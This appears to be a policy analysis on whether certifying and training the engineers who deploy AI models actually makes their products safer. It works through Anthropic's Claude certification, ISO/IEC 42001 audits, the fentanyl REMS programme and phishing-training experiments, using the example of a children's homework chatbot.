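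Only employees of firms in the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's programme for companies that help customers use Claude, may take the exams. Joining is free, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026), new firms start by committing to at least ten certified practitioners. A consultancy with six employees probably could not meet that requirement. The school-services company is outside the network, so the support worker who can switch off the age check could not get certified.

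Candidates have 120 minutes to answer multiple-choice and scenario questions, without notes or AI assistance. The exam company Pearson supervises them, either online or at a test centre, and checks their government-issued ID. Anthropic charges between $99 and $175 before discounts. The pass mark for all four exams is 720 on a scale of 100 to 1,000. The scale adjusts for small differences in difficulty between versions of an exam, so a score of 720 does not mean that 72% of the answers were correct.

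Anthropic's *Certification policies* allow four attempts at an exam in 12 months, and each one costs the full fee. A candidate who fails must wait 14 days before trying again, then 30 days after a second failure and 90 after a third. These limits make a lucky pass much less likely than in a course with instant retakes. Anthropic can also revoke the credential of anyone who cheats, and it may act against a firm if it sees a pattern of misconduct among employees. The exams are available only in English, which puts some competent engineers at a disadvantage.

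Anthropic's credentials last 12 months. They originally lasted six, and Anthropic extended the ones people already held when it changed the period. To renew, holders review what has changed and pass an unsupervised, open-book online assessment, which they can attempt as many times as they like. Renewal is very weak evidence that they still understand the material, but it may be useful because it gives engineers a reason to read about the changes.

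Anthropic says certification holders may have to pass the new version if the exam changes substantially. Without such a change, someone who passed in October 2026 could still be certified in 2029 based on one supervised exam.

### How much of each exam concerns safe use

Exam-preparation companies list the sections of each exam and the weight of each section. The figures below are from August 2026 or earlier.

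| Exam | Section closest to safe use | Largest section |
|---|---|---|
| Associate: Foundations | Governance, Risk and Responsible Use, 15% | Output Evaluation and Validation, 21% |
| Developer: Foundations | Security and Safety, 8.1% | Applications and Integration, 33.1% |
| Architect: Foundations | No section of its own | Agentic Architecture and Orchestration, 27% |
| Architect: Professional | Governance, Safety and Risk Management, 14% | Integration, 19% |

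The engineers who build the products therefore face fewer questions under a safety heading than the Associates, many of whom will never write any code. This is partly because some safe-use topics appear under other headings. Tutorials Dojo's *CCAO-F Claude Certified Associate Foundations Study Guide* lists deciding when an expert should review an answer as part of output evaluation, so more than 15% of that exam concerns safe use. The Architect: Foundations exam has no safety section, but it does cover when an AI agent should hand a case to a person. It also covers why ordinary software should enforce any rule that must always hold, since instructions in a prompt sometimes fail. This matters a great deal for the homework chatbot. CloudThat, a training company, describes every question in that exam as a scenario that requires a design decision.

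Tutorials Dojo's *CCDV-F Claude Certified Developer Foundations Study Guide* lists jailbreaks, data leakage, personal information and "layered guardrails" as Security and Safety topics for the Developer exam. An engineer who understands why guardrails need layers would probably see why the child-safety prompt is not enough alone. But an engineer can pass without understanding this, because Anthropic sets only an overall pass mark, though it reports a percentage for each section. If the pass mark were 70%, someone who got every Security and Safety question wrong would need about 76% of the remaining marks.

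None of the section titles mentions Anthropic's Usage Policy, which contains the rules that the chatbot's builders must follow. Candidates must agree to the policy when they register for an exam, but this is only a routine signature. According to a preparation course on Udemy, an online marketplace for courses, the Associate exam covers following "organizational ai policies", which could easily mean the policies of the candidate's own employer.

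The Architect: Professional exam covers law and oversight in more depth. Tutorials Dojo's *CCAR-P Claude Certified Architect Professional Study Guide* includes human review of high-impact outputs and names the EU's data protection regulation, the US health privacy law and the US government's security programme for cloud services. None of these is mainly about children, so an architect could prepare thoroughly for the exam without coming across the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

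### OpenAI's courses and Amazon's exam

OpenAI launched its first certification courses in December 2025, as part of a plan to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. One course, AI Foundations, runs inside ChatGPT and teaches employees to use AI at work. The other trains teachers to use ChatGPT. Both are for people who use a finished product. A teacher who learned to check ChatGPT's answers might supervise the homework chatbot better, but Ferreira would not learn from the same lesson which safeguards she has to build.

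In July 2026 a Pearson executive, Vishaal Gupta, called Anthropic's programme the first proctored certification from an AI lab. If that is right, OpenAI's courses did not lead to a proctored exam at the time. Pearson sells the proctoring, so it has an interest in presenting proctoring as an advance.

Cloud companies have offered supervised AI exams for longer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its AI Practitioner exam in 2024 for people who work with AI on its services but do not necessarily build it. Pearson supervises this exam too. In the original version, 14% of the marks were for responsible AI and another 14% for security, compliance and governance. The combined 28% is well above the share for a safety or governance section in any Claude exam.

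However, AWS also sets only an overall pass mark, so a candidate can pass despite a poor result on responsible AI. The content is general, and AWS resells models from many developers. Someone who can explain bias and transparency may never have read the usage policy of the developer whose model they use.

### Certified staff and partner tiers

When Anthropic's exam was new, firms had little to gain from having more employees pass it. *Claude Certified Architect*, an early Q&A from Anthropic, told firms that the certification would not affect their partner standing. By June 2026, Anthropic had made certified staff one of the main requirements for each partner tier.

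| Tier | Active certified people | Customers using Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

A person counts as "active" if they hold a current credential and have used Claude in the past 90 days. Anthropic lists each firm's tier and certified team in a public directory that customers use to find someone to hire. Firms in higher tiers also pay less for exams.

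The number of certified consultants rose from 10,000 in early June to 36,000 in late July. By 31 August it was about 75,000, according to *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026). The 85,000 in the title counts credentials, and some people hold more than one. The increase followed the new tier rules. Anthropic probably also contributed to it by launching three new exams in July, letting Global Premier firms take all exams free until the end of August, and scheduling an extra review of firms' tiers for 1 October.

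Accenture has publicly pledged to have 50,000 certified professionals, PwC 30,000, and eight other large consultancies between 10,000 and 20,000 each. The ten pledges add up to 200,000, more than twice the number of people certified by the end of August. KPMG has pledged 15,000. Some of its staff cheated on internal exams in several countries, which is a good reason to have Pearson supervise the certification exams.

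The tiers favour large firms because they depend on the number of certified people, not their share of the workforce. KPMG, with more than 276,000 people, could meet the Global Premier headcount by certifying fewer than 0.4% of them, while a 50-person specialist in children's software could certify everyone and still not qualify for Preferred. Anthropic says that every firm faces the same requirements and that size does not raise the tier, which is true in the sense that no firm gets an exemption.

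Rewarding firms for the number of certified staff they have gives them a reason to certify whoever is most likely to pass. These may be the people who decide what gets deployed, or recent graduates between projects. The incentive does not make the exam easier, and a firm that wants 1,000 passes will probably train more people properly than it otherwise would. But a firm's total is a better measure of how much it has invested in certification than of how carefully it builds.

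Anthropic can answer that headcount is only one requirement. A firm also needs working deployments and customers who will vouch for it in public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows* (2026) quotes Karl Kadon, the company's head of partner experience, as saying that not "just anybody can call themselves a partner". These requirements should keep out firms that earn certifications but build nothing. However, a customer can be satisfied without knowing whether a deployment is safe. A school could be pleased with a chatbot that raises marks and not know that its filter ignores photographs.

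The published tier thresholds do not include a firm's safety record, although Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* allows immediate removal of a firm for a breach of the Usage Policy that creates a material risk. A careless firm that nobody has caught can therefore hold the same tier as a careful one.

### From a credential to a safe chatbot

Suppose a school sees in the directory that a consultancy has 15 certified people. To conclude from this that the consultancy's chatbot is safe, the school has to assume that one of those people works on the chatbot and has a say in what is released, that the exam covered the relevant rules, and that the rules and the model have not changed since the exam.

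The assumption that certified people do the work is especially doubtful at a large firm. If KPMG certifies 15,000 of its 276,000 people, about 5.4% of its staff will be certified, and a randomly chosen team of four would have about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. The real figure should be higher, because a sensible manager would put certified engineers on Claude projects, but a customer cannot tell how much higher from the total number of certified staff.

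Anthropic gives each firm the total number of its certifications but no detailed breakdown, so even the consultancy's director may not be able to tell from Anthropic's records which engineers are certified. Ferreira can show her director or a school her digital badge, which she keeps if she changes jobs. If she leaves, the chatbot loses its certified engineer, and the school may not hear about it.

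The model can also change while the credential is still current. Suppose Ferreira passes in March, and in September the consultancy moves the chatbot to a new model that accepts speech directly. The Developer exam covers the possibility that a new release will behave differently, so it may have prepared her in a general way, but it could not have covered this particular release. She has to read the new documentation to learn what the release does, and her badge doesn't show whether she has read it.

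Anthropic describes the credential more strongly in its announcement than in its policies for candidates. It announced that certification establishes that a person "has demonstrated the skills their role demands", but it tells candidates that certification "isn't a guarantee of your skills". Both statements can be true, because a person can demonstrate a skill in the exam and later lose or neglect it, but customers are more likely to read the announcement.

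The best argument for the programme is that a supervised exam matched to an engineer's role is much better evidence of engineering skill than the course-completion certificates that came before it, and a skilled engineer is more likely to build a filter that works. Steve Corfield, who runs Anthropic's partnerships, told Millward that the workforce AI needs "barely exists today" and that somebody has to set the standard for it. A general exam is a reasonable place to start, since Anthropic could hardly write one for every kind of product.

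For products that serve children, a developer could require more without writing a new exam. It could require the consultancy to name the certified person who approves each release of the chatbot and to report when that person leaves. It could also add a short supervised module on the child-safety guidelines. Candidates would have to answer every critical question correctly, and holders would have to retake the module whenever the guidelines change. These requirements would cost more and result in fewer certified people, so they would fit badly with a programme that rewards firms for the number of certified staff they have.

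### Certifying an organisation

A firm can also be certified. The best-known certification for AI is to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The bodies that wrote the standard do not certify anyone, so the consultancy would hire an independent certification company. Its auditors would first read the consultancy's documents and then check whether staff work the way the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

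The auditors examine how the consultancy manages AI. They look for an AI policy, named responsibilities, a method of assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and evidence that the firm corrects its mistakes. They would check that the consultancy has a process for testing the chatbot, but they would not normally do lengthy tests of their own to see whether it can be made to produce unsuitable content. The consultancy chooses the scope of its certificate, which might cover its accounting software and leave out the chatbot.

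Some of the requirements concern what staff know. The consultancy must decide what competence people need if their work affects its AI, make sure they have it, and keep evidence of it. The standard's list of controls also includes using AI systems in line with their intended use and accompanying documentation. An auditor who checked that control could ask to see the developer's guidelines and then ask Ferreira how she applies them to photographs.

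Whether this happens depends on the auditor. The standard applies to organisations of every kind, so it does not name any developer's instructions or require a test on them. Auditors work from samples, and one with two days at the consultancy might check that Ferreira's training record is in order and move on. A firm can also leave out a control if it can justify doing so. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that somebody at the consultancy is responsible for AI risks and that the firm keeps records, but weak evidence that its engineers understand the rules for a particular model.

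A developer can make the certificate more useful by checking the scope stated on it and asking for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls that the firm applies. The developer could also ask the consultancy to include the child-safety guidelines among the requirements that its management system has to meet. The auditors would then have a specific document to check and a reason to ask who has read it.

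### Whether certified people and firms work more safely

Anthropic's exams are less than a year old, so researchers have had little time to compare the products of certified and uncertified engineers. Results from studies of older certifications are mixed.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, using independent tests for problems such as spam and spyware. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, probably because the seal was easy to get and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a stricter scheme, did not show the same pattern.

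Certification to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, had better results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others, and that certification reduced them by about another 20%. This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which is also a management system standard. But the result may not carry over, because an employer usually finds out when a worker gets hurt, while the consultancy may never find out that the chatbot has upset a child.

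Claude certification is harder to get than the TRUSTe seal was, because candidates have to pass a supervised exam. But as with the seal, firms want it partly to attract customers. Anthropic could test whether firms with certified staff violate its policies less often, because it knows which firms have them and monitors traffic for violations. It could compare violations per million requests at firms with many certified engineers and at similar firms with none, and then check whether a firm's rate falls after its engineers pass.

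## Whether understanding shows in the deployment

One well-documented attempt to train outsiders and then check what they did comes from medicine. Fast-acting fentanyl medicines relieve sudden bursts of cancer pain, but they can fatally slow the breathing of people who are not opioid-tolerant, meaning those who don't already take strong opioids around the clock. In 2012 the FDA began requiring the manufacturers to train and enrol everyone who prescribed these medicines to outpatients. The prescribers did not work for the manufacturers, just as Ferreira does not work for the developer. But the manufacturers had a regulator's backing, and pharmacies were supposed to refuse prescriptions from anyone who had not enrolled.

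### What fentanyl prescribers knew and what they did

According to HCPLive's *REMS Program for Transmucosal Immediate-release Fentanyl Products is Operational*, prescribers had to review the training, answer all 11 questions of a knowledge test correctly and sign a form to enrol. For each new patient, the prescriber and the patient also signed an agreement about the risks. Until that agreement arrived, the patient could get at most three prescriptions in the first ten working days, according to an FDA briefing document (2018). Most pharmacies sent each prescription electronically to a central system, which rejected it if a required agreement was missing or the prescriber had not enrolled.

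Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*, examined 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme. Twelve months after the programme began, only 35 of 302 surveyed prescribers (11.6%) wrongly said they could prescribe the medicines to patients who were not opioid-tolerant. Later surveys gave similar results. Yet insurance claims analysed for the 60-month report indicated that between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients, depending on the product, were not opioid-tolerant. The documents contain no report of the programme removing a prescriber for inappropriate prescribing.

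Ignorance of the rule probably can't explain all of this. Suppose the 11.6% who got the question wrong gave the medicines only to patients who were not tolerant, and everyone else followed the rule. Each misinformed prescriber would have needed about four times as many patients as each of the others to account for even 34.6% of patients, and more than nine times as many to account for 55.4%.

Still, the figures do not show that the same people knew the rule and broke it. The surveys counted prescribers and the claims counted patients, so a busy prescriber who never answered a survey could greatly affect the claims figure without affecting the survey figure. The FDA noted that the survey samples were not random and that many people did not respond. For the claims, which dated from 2012 to 2015, the manufacturers inferred tolerance from the opioids that pharmacies had dispensed to each patient,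 so a patient who had received opioids in hospital might have looked non-tolerant. The FDA later told the manufacturers to study whether this method was valid.

In the 48-month survey, 34.2% of prescribers said they prescribed the medicines for chronic non-cancer pain. In the 60-month survey, only about 18% believed that the FDA had approved this use. If both surveys were roughly right, they suggest that a good number of prescribers knew they were departing from the approved use. This is legal for US doctors, so they may have seen it as medical judgment rather than breaking a rule.

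The programme's paperwork also became less informative. At first, the prescriber had to declare, "My patient is opioid tolerant." Some prescribers objected that the form restricted their judgment, and in November 2013 the programme replaced that declaration with one that the prescriber understood which patients count as tolerant. A pharmacist or auditor could have checked the original declaration against the patient's records, but not the new one. The FDA said it was unclear how the change affected prescribing. An AI developer would lose information in the same way if it replaced a deployer's declaration that "our filter checks photographs" with "we understand that filters should check photographs".

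### Evidence that the programme changed conduct

The most favourable evidence comes from *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019). The study analysed 99,601 prescriptions filled between 2010 and 2014 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. It projected the trend from before the risk mitigation programme started and compared the projection with what happened.

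Before the programme, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share fell by 22.5%, or about six percentage points, when the programme started, and then kept falling by about 2% a month. Total prescribing dropped by 26.7%, began to climb again about a year later and returned almost to its earlier level, but the improvement in first prescriptions lasted.

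This is good evidence that a programme for outsiders can change their conduct, but weaker evidence that the teaching caused the change, because the test, the forms and the pharmacy checks were all introduced at the same time. The number of prescribers also fell sharply and stayed down. Some of the people who dropped out may have been those who knew least about the medicines, in which case the programme improved prescribing partly by discouraging them. A long course could have the same effect for an AI developer by driving away firms that had never thought about child safety, though those firms might build their chatbots on another model instead.

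Fleischman and colleagues' result is compatible with the manufacturers' figures, because the two analyses covered different patients and defined tolerance differently, and because a programme can reduce a problem but leave much of it in place.

In December 2020 the FDA approved a stricter version. The FDA's *REMS Modification Notification*, the letter that ordered the change, stated that a patient leaflet and a communication plan were not enough to reduce the risk. From March 2021, prescribers had to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to verify it before dispensing. Everyone also had to retrain, pass a new test and enrol again. For the homework chatbot, the equivalent would be to ask for evidence about the filter with every release instead of relying on Ferreira's test result from last spring.

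It is hard to say how well this worked. The FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* acknowledged that some prescribers and pharmacies had trouble re-enrolling, which made it difficult for some patients to get their medicine. In August 2024 the manufacturers announced that they would stop production, and by mid-September fewer than 150 patients were left, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* (2024), which does not give the share who were opioid-tolerant. The number of patients had fallen from about 24,000 in 2010 to 5,000 in 2017, well before the stricter rules. Anson, in *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued*, quotes a patient who blamed the paperwork, and also mentions high prices and the cost of opioid lawsuits.

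Spain offers a clearer comparison between telling prescribers about a rule and building it into their work. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues, 2026) tracked supplies of the same kind of medicine to pharmacies in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife. In February 2018, the national medicines agency warned prescribers to keep to the approved uses. Consumption was 2.84% higher in the second half of that year than in the first. In April 2019, the regional government changed the electronic prescribing system to require that each new prescription be linked to an approved use. In July 2021, the health ministry added a check before pharmacies could dispense new treatments. Annual consumption fell by about 55% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 34% in Spain as a whole.

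The supply data do not show whether the patients who stopped getting fentanyl were the ones who should not have had it. There was no comparison group, and on El Hierro, an island of about 11,000 people, consumption more than quadrupled despite the restrictions. But the timing suggests that prescribers responded more to a required step in their daily software than to a warning. Likewise, a developer might achieve more by having its API reject photographs from children's products that have not declared an image filter than by emailing the consultancy about filters again.

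### The phishing experiment at UC San Diego Health

None of the fentanyl studies randomly assigned people to training, but *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, about one a month each. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

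The hospital system randomly divided its employees into five groups. People in the control group who clicked a link in a phishing email saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

The training lowered the average failure rate by only about 2% (1.7%, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*). The employees also took a separate cybersecurity course every year, and those who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it months before. The choice of email mattered far more, with failure rates ranging from 1% or 2% for some emails to more than 30% for others.

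Ho and colleagues found that part of the reason was unfinished training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. Ho and colleagues leave open whether interactive training works when people finish it or careful people are more likely to finish it.

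An earlier experiment had a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company showed a training page to half of the participants when they fell for a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) observed that such training can leave employees confused or overconfident, which may partly explain the result.

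Employers ran these experiments on their own staff, over whom they had authority. An AI developer has less influence over Ferreira, so it might expect even less from a training page. But staff have only a moment in a busy day to spot a fake email, while Ferreira may have a week to decide whether to release photographs, and she can look up the rule and ask a colleague. Training might help more with decisions like hers, though these studies provide no evidence that it does.

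The experiments are more directly useful as a model for measurement. If UC San Diego Health had sent harder emails in spring and easier ones in autumn, failures would have fallen and the training would have looked successful. Only comparison with the control group could have exposed the mistake. A developer that wants to know whether its course makes chatbots safer should offer it to a random half of new deployers first and run the same checks on both halves' products.

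### What a developer can check

A deployment check is an inspection or test of the running product. A developer can do one in several ways, but each misses something.

| Check | What the developer can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | How the chatbot answers an invented pupil | Real pupils' conversations, and features that only some schools have switched on |
| Configuration review | The model's instructions, the filter's settings and the age check, on the day of the review | Settings the consultancy keeps confidential for its client, and changes made the next day |
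| Signals in API traffic | Whether each request carries the codes that the developer requires | Whether the codes are true |
| Sampled outputs | What the model wrote in real conversations | Everything, if the developer does not store the traffic; otherwise, what the child saw after filtering |
| Structured interviews | How staff say they make decisions | What they do under pressure, and anything that a contract with a school stops them discussing |

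Test conversations are the easiest to arrange, because the developer needs only a pupil account. A tester pretends to be an 11-year-old, asks about fractions, and then steers the conversation towards violence, sex or self-harm. Some conversations should be long, since the safeguards of some AI toys held at first and failed after 20 minutes or more. The number of conversations also matters, because even if 300 produce no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean about 100 failures a day for a chatbot that has 10,000 daily conversations.

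A configuration review can reveal the cause of a failure. If the chatbot describes a stabbing in detail, the settings may show that the filter checks pupils' questions but not the model's answers. The developer may be able to see the model's instructions without asking the consultancy, because the chatbot sends them to the API with each request. But the filter runs on the consultancy's own servers, so the developer has to ask about its settings.

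API signals are pieces of information that the integrator's software attaches to each request. OpenAI's version is a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user without revealing the person's name. If the homework chatbot sends a separate code for each pupil, the developer can notice that one pupil keeps asking for sexual stories and tell the consultancy which account to look at. The developer could also require codes for the age group and the filter version.

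Although a missing code is easy to detect, the presence of a code is weak evidence that the engineer understood the training, because the engineer may have copied it from an example or a coding agent may have added it. Some errors show up in the traffic. If the school-services company says it has 5,000 pupils and every request carries the same code, somebody has misunderstood what the code is for.

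Sampled outputs would be the best evidence of what happens to real children, but privacy rules can prevent sampling. Under its zero-data-retention rule, the developer keeps no conversations with pupils under 13. If its privacy terms allow, it could have automated classifiers scan the traffic as it passes and keep only a count of problems. Or it could ask the consultancy to review a random sample under the consultancy's own privacy duties and report the totals, though it would then be relying on the consultancy's honesty again.

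Even a developer that stores traffic sees the model's answers only as they were before filtering. Suppose the model writes something violent and the consultancy's filter blocks it. The developer's records contain the violent answer, while the pupil saw "Let's get back to your homework." If the filter were broken, the pupil would see the violent answer, but the developer's records would be the same.

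Interviews can fill in some of this. The interviewer should ask about specific past events, because people describe what they intend to do more favorably than what they usually do. "Tell me about the last feature you delayed" is better than "Do you check features before release?" The interviewer can then ask for the message or ticket from that day. If Ferreira produces a note from October that reads "Holding photos, filter is text only", that is much stronger evidence than any answer she could prepare.

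### A check for each statement

Each of the five decisions on the chatbot's list of requirements needs its own check, because a general safety test of the chatbot would not cover the support desk.

| What the person must do | Check | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The lead engineer holds any new kind of input until the filter covers it | Send a harmless phrase that the filter should block, by every route a pupil can use: typing, photograph, speech | The director overruled her |
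| The engineer who writes the model's instructions makes the chatbot disclose that it is an AI system | Ask "Are you a real person?" in 20 different ways, some of them late in a long conversation | The instructions are right, and the model drifted away from them |
| The director can name the privacy laws that apply and who checked the product | Create a test pupil, record what data the app sends and to whom, and compare this with the legal officer's list | A supplier changed its component after the legal officer's review |
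| The support worker leaves the age check on | Have a school that has agreed to help ask for it to be switched off, then see whether it is still on | The worker's manager tells staff to give schools whatever they want |
| The complaints handler sends reports of sexual or violent content to the safety contact the same day | File a marked test complaint and time its arrival | The handler forwarded it at once, and the safety contact was on holiday |

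The last two checks take place at the school-services company, which has no contract with the developer. The consultancy would have to get the company's permission, and the company should tell its staff that such tests happen, but not when. Otherwise a support worker who gave in to a persistent caller could reasonably feel tricked.

Repeating the checks makes them more informative. A single call to the support desk tests only the worker who answers. If six workers can switch off the age check and one of them would do it on request, the call has a one-in-six chance of reaching that worker. A log of every time someone switched the check off would cover all six, and the developer could read it in less time than it would take to make the calls.

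### Audits of products in OpenAI's store

Researchers have checked some deployed products in bulk. OpenAI lets users create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and share them in a store. Some of these GPTs have "Actions", which connect them to outside services and can send those services a user's data.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. The researchers used a language model to classify the data each Action collected and compare it with the privacy policy. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more kinds of data, and several collected sensitive information such as passwords, a practice OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed the data they collected.

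The Actions' makers had met at least one of OpenAI's requirements, supplying a link to a privacy policy, more often than this suggests, because that is much easier than supplying an accurate policy. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) checked the links for 109 outside domains that GPTs used and found that 92 led to an accessible policy. Most of the others were broken or led only to a company's home page, and one GPT's maker had filled in the required box with a placeholder address of the kind that programmers use in examples. The researchers write that OpenAI required the link but did not review what it led to.

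Some violations were visible without any technical work. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several chatbots with that label, although OpenAI had banned GPTs for romantic relationships. The researchers also warned that makers could get around a ban on particular words by using synonyms, which would show a fairly good understanding of the rule.

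These studies describe the store in 2024 and 2025. Many custom GPTs are hobby projects, and a consultancy with paying clients probably takes more care. The figures also depend on how accurately the researchers' software classified each product, and errors can distort an audit badly when violations are rare.

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 children's chatbots, 100 of which break a rule. Its automated checker correctly flags 95% of the chatbots that break the rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't, which makes 95 correct flags and 45 wrong ones. The developer would then report a violation rate of 14% instead of the true 10%, and about a third of the firms it accused would have done nothing wrong. A person should therefore review each flagged chatbot before the developer contacts the firm. To measure the checker's error rates, people also need to review a random sample of the chatbots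 it passed.

### Bringing in a third party

A developer that audits its own customers has a financial interest in the result, as the fentanyl manufacturers did. *Study Evaluates How an Opioid's REMS Did Not Work as Intended* (Brennan, 2019) summarises an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA* which proposed that a neutral third party run such programmes and that the assessments be public. Rollman and colleagues had needed five years to obtain the documents for their study.

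*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype process for outside assessment of AI systems. The assessor first identifies the people in each role, from the organisation's leaders and developers to the system's users and the communities it affects, then interviews them using a separate set of questions for each role. The assessor also collects documents, data and code, and uses a table of good practices to grade each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor grades the process and the outcome separately.

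For the homework chatbot, the process grade might cover how the consultancy decides that a feature is ready, and the outcome grade might cover what the filter caught in tests. A consultancy with a poor process grade could still get a good outcome grade by luck. Kim and colleagues assume that a better process generally leads to a better outcome, and say that testing this would take long-term studies.

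The assessor also gives the whole system one of four overall grades, the lowest of which is for inadequate access. This grade is sensible because without it, an assessor turned away by the school-services company would have to leave the support desk out of the report, and a reader might assume the desk was fine.

The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm and on one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They also presented the method to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Kim and colleagues report early signs that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system, but they describe the evidence as exploratory. Members of the research team carried out both trials, so other assessors might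 find the method harder to use. Neither trial examined a system in everyday use, because the firm had already retired the document tool and the agency was still testing the housing tool.

At that rate, assessing the chatbot might take ten hours of interviews plus the time to study the documents. This would be reasonable for a product that thousands of children use, but excessive for a spelling game that a teacher has built for one class.

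### From the product back to the person

A chatbot can pass a check even if its engineers don't understand the rule, because the consultancy reused an old template or the developer's own safeguards caught everything the tester tried. In a made-up example, 90% of chatbots whose engineers understand the rule pass the filter check, as do 60% of those whose engineers don't. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises a 50% probability of understanding to only 60%.

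A failed check is more informative about understanding, but it is far from conclusive. Out of 100 such chatbots, half of them built by engineers who understand the rule, 25 would fail, including five built by engineers who understood it. Perhaps a director wanted to launch before the school term, or the filter for photographs cost too much. Retraining these five engineers would waste their time and leave the chatbots unchanged.

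A developer learns more by checking a product just after it changes. An old template may include a filter for typed text, but it won't cover a photograph feature that the consultancy added last week. Suppose that 85% of engineers who understand the rule extend the filter before releasing photographs, and that 20% of the others do so by chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.25 and raises the probability that an engineer understands the rule from 50% to about 81%. A developer that can make only two checks a year would do better to save them for new features.

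Combining a deployment check with a comprehension test helps the developer decide what to do next.

| Engineer's test | Chatbot's check | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The engineer understands the rule and can act on it | Check again after the next big change |
| Pass | Fail | Someone overruled the engineer, money or time ran out, or someone else took the test | Ask who approved the release and why |
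| Fail | Pass | A template, a colleague or the developer's own safeguards are protecting pupils | Find out which, and tell the engineer not to remove it |
| Fail | Fail | The engineer does not understand the rule | Fix the chatbot first, then teach the engineer |

In the second row, old messages are often the best evidence. If Ferreira wrote to her director in March that the filter did not cover photographs, and the director replied that the schools were waiting, she understood the rule but lacked the authority to apply it. If she wrote that the child-safety prompt would handle photographs, her pass on the test was misleading. The developer can tell these cases apart only if the consultancy shares the messages, and a firm that has knowingly released an unsafe feature has good reason to refuse.

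## Deployers the developer cannot compel

If the consultancy refuses to hand over Ferreira's messages, the developer cannot discipline anyone there. It can only withhold something the consultancy wants, such as access to a model or a place in a directory. This leverage depends on how much the consultancy wants those things, and a firm that has already downloaded an open-weight model may want nothing more from its developer.

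### Four positions

The developer's influence over the consultancy would depend on how the consultancy got its model. It would be greatest if the consultancy were a certified partner, because the developer could then require tests, named staff and audits in the partner agreement. If the consultancy refused, it would risk losing its partner tier and listing.

In the case described, the consultancy is a direct API customer. It has accepted the developer's terms, and every request from the chatbot goes to the developer's servers. The developer can require a declaration before it issues an API key (the password that software uses to reach the model), and it can require the person who approves releases to answer a few questions. It could also require a supervised exam, but most customers would probably go elsewhere.

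If the consultancy bought the model through a cloud reseller, the developer could demand only what the reseller had agreed to collect. The developer might not know Ferreira's name, and the reseller might hold the traffic data.

A developer that releases open weights can set conditions on its own download page, but it has almost no influence after the download. It can test a deployer's chatbot only as any member of the public could, and only if it learns that the chatbot exists and runs on its model.

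| Position | Attestation | Comprehension test | Certification | Deployment check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified partner | Yes, for each product | Yes, for named staff | Yes | Yes, if the agreement allows audits | Whether certified people make the decisions |
| Direct API customer | Yes, before it gets a key | Yes, at least for risky uses | Only if it badly wants the model | Traffic and test conversations; settings if it cooperates | Who really took the test, and how the filter behaves for real pupils |
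| Customer through a reseller | Through the reseller's form or terms | Only if the reseller agrees to require it | Rarely | Whatever the reseller allows | Often who the engineers are, and sometimes what the product is |
| User of open weights | On the official download page only | On the official download page only | No | Only products that the developer can find and use | Who runs the model, for whom, and with what changes |

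In all four positions the school-services company, whose support worker can switch off the age check, is one step further away.

### Levers and the evidence they can buy

Control over access gives the developer its strongest leverage, because the chatbot does not work without access. The developer can grant it in stages. It might allow testing with invented pupils after receiving Ferreira's signed declaration, use with the first 200 real pupils after a sound answer about photographs, and use with the rest after a deployment check. A misunderstanding that surfaces in the first month then affects 200 children instead of 5,000.

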